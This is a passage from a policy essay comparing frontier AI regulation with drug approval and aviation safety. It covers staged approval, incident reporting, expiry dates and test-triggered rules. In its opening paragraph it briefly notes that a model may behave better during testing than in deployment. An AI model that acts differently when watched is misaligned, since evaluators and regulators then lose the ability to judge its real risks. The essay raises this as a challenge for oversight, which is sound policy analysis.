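Drug-style approval fits frontier AI poorly on testing, which is the most important condition. Researchers can count how many of a thousand patients in a drug trial develop liver damage. They have no such sample for a catastrophe that has never happened, and a model may behave better during a test than in use. Approval fits AI better on visibility, because it is difficult to hide the development of a frontier model while training needs so much computing power, although hiding it would become easier if training needed less.

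Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for requiring approval of AI may not exist yet but could develop. The United States developed its drug approval system gradually. A 1906 law let officials remove bad medicines from sale, review before sale began in the 1930s, and from 1962 companies had to prove that their drugs worked. Advances in statistics and pharmacology made each stage practical. AI regulators could likewise begin with registration and reports, and learn which tests predict real harm. Carpenter and Ezell admit that, under this approach, the worst accident might happen before regulators have learned enough.

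### What aviation adds

Aviation is the most encouraging precedent, since fatal accidents have declined for decades while flying has grown. Early American airlines wanted federal safety rules because nervous passengers stayed away, and Congress agreed in 1926. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) argues that regulation can likewise help AI spread by making it safe to use.

Learning from accidents was easier in aviation because aircraft of one type are nearly identical and stay in service for decades. A fault found in one leads to repairs in all of them. Copies of an AI model are also identical, and a developer can correct them all in a day. But a new model may behave differently, and some of the lessons from earlier models will be out of date.

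The Boeing 737 MAX shows how safety approval can fail even under mature regulation. Regulators approved it as an update of an older aircraft and left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. New flight-control software contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. AI developers also release updates of earlier models and do most of their own testing, so a regulator should ask what an update can do that the earlier model could not, even if the change looks small.

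### Rules that change with the evidence

When nobody knows how strict a rule should be, it helps to choose one that is easy to correct. Regulators can design such a rule in several ways, some better supported by evidence than others.

Staged approval lets a company reach more users as it gathers evidence, much as drug trials move from a few volunteers to thousands of patients. This limits the harm from a bad product while still letting some people use a good one. Drug regulators have long experience with this approach, and it has a clear weakness, which is that companies are slower to finish required studies once they can sell the drug. Carpenter and Ezell cite a finding that companies owed the FDA 85 follow-up studies on new drugs approved in 2008 and had fulfilled only 26 of these commitments five years later. An AI regulator could avoid this by requiring companies to finish the studies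 from each release before allowing a wider one.

Incident reporting costs little and supplies the record that regulators lack. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots and controllers can report mistakes, usually without a penalty if they were unintentional. The system may have contributed to the steady fall in aviation deaths, but engines, radar and training improved in the same years, so nobody can say how much the reports helped. One work in Hatz's review proposes that AI developers decide in advance which events they must report, which would make it harder to justify leaving out an embarrassing one. Experience with medicines suggests that a standard reporting system will take years to build.

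Expiry dates force legislators to reconsider a rule, which should counter the tendency of regulation to tighten more easily than it loosens, but the results have been disappointing. Colorado passed a law in 1976 that ended state agencies unless legislators renewed them, and most other states soon copied it. Several later abandoned the practice, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies. Congress has renewed the yearly ban on trials of edited embryos every time. Expiry can also remove a useful safeguard, because legislators may take a few years without a disaster as proof that a rare one will never happen. Expiry dates suit rules whose effects show up quickly, such as those on DNA screening.

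Rules triggered by test results apply a safeguard only when a model shows a dangerous ability. A model that cannot help anyone make a pathogen would be exempt from the strictest duties, however much computing power was used to train it. AI companies already use such triggers in their own safety frameworks, but there is little evidence yet of how well they work. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators tested whether the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could survive a downturn, but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices. AI tests can also miss a danger, so whoever sets the triggers should revise them whenever an incident report describes something the tests did not look for.
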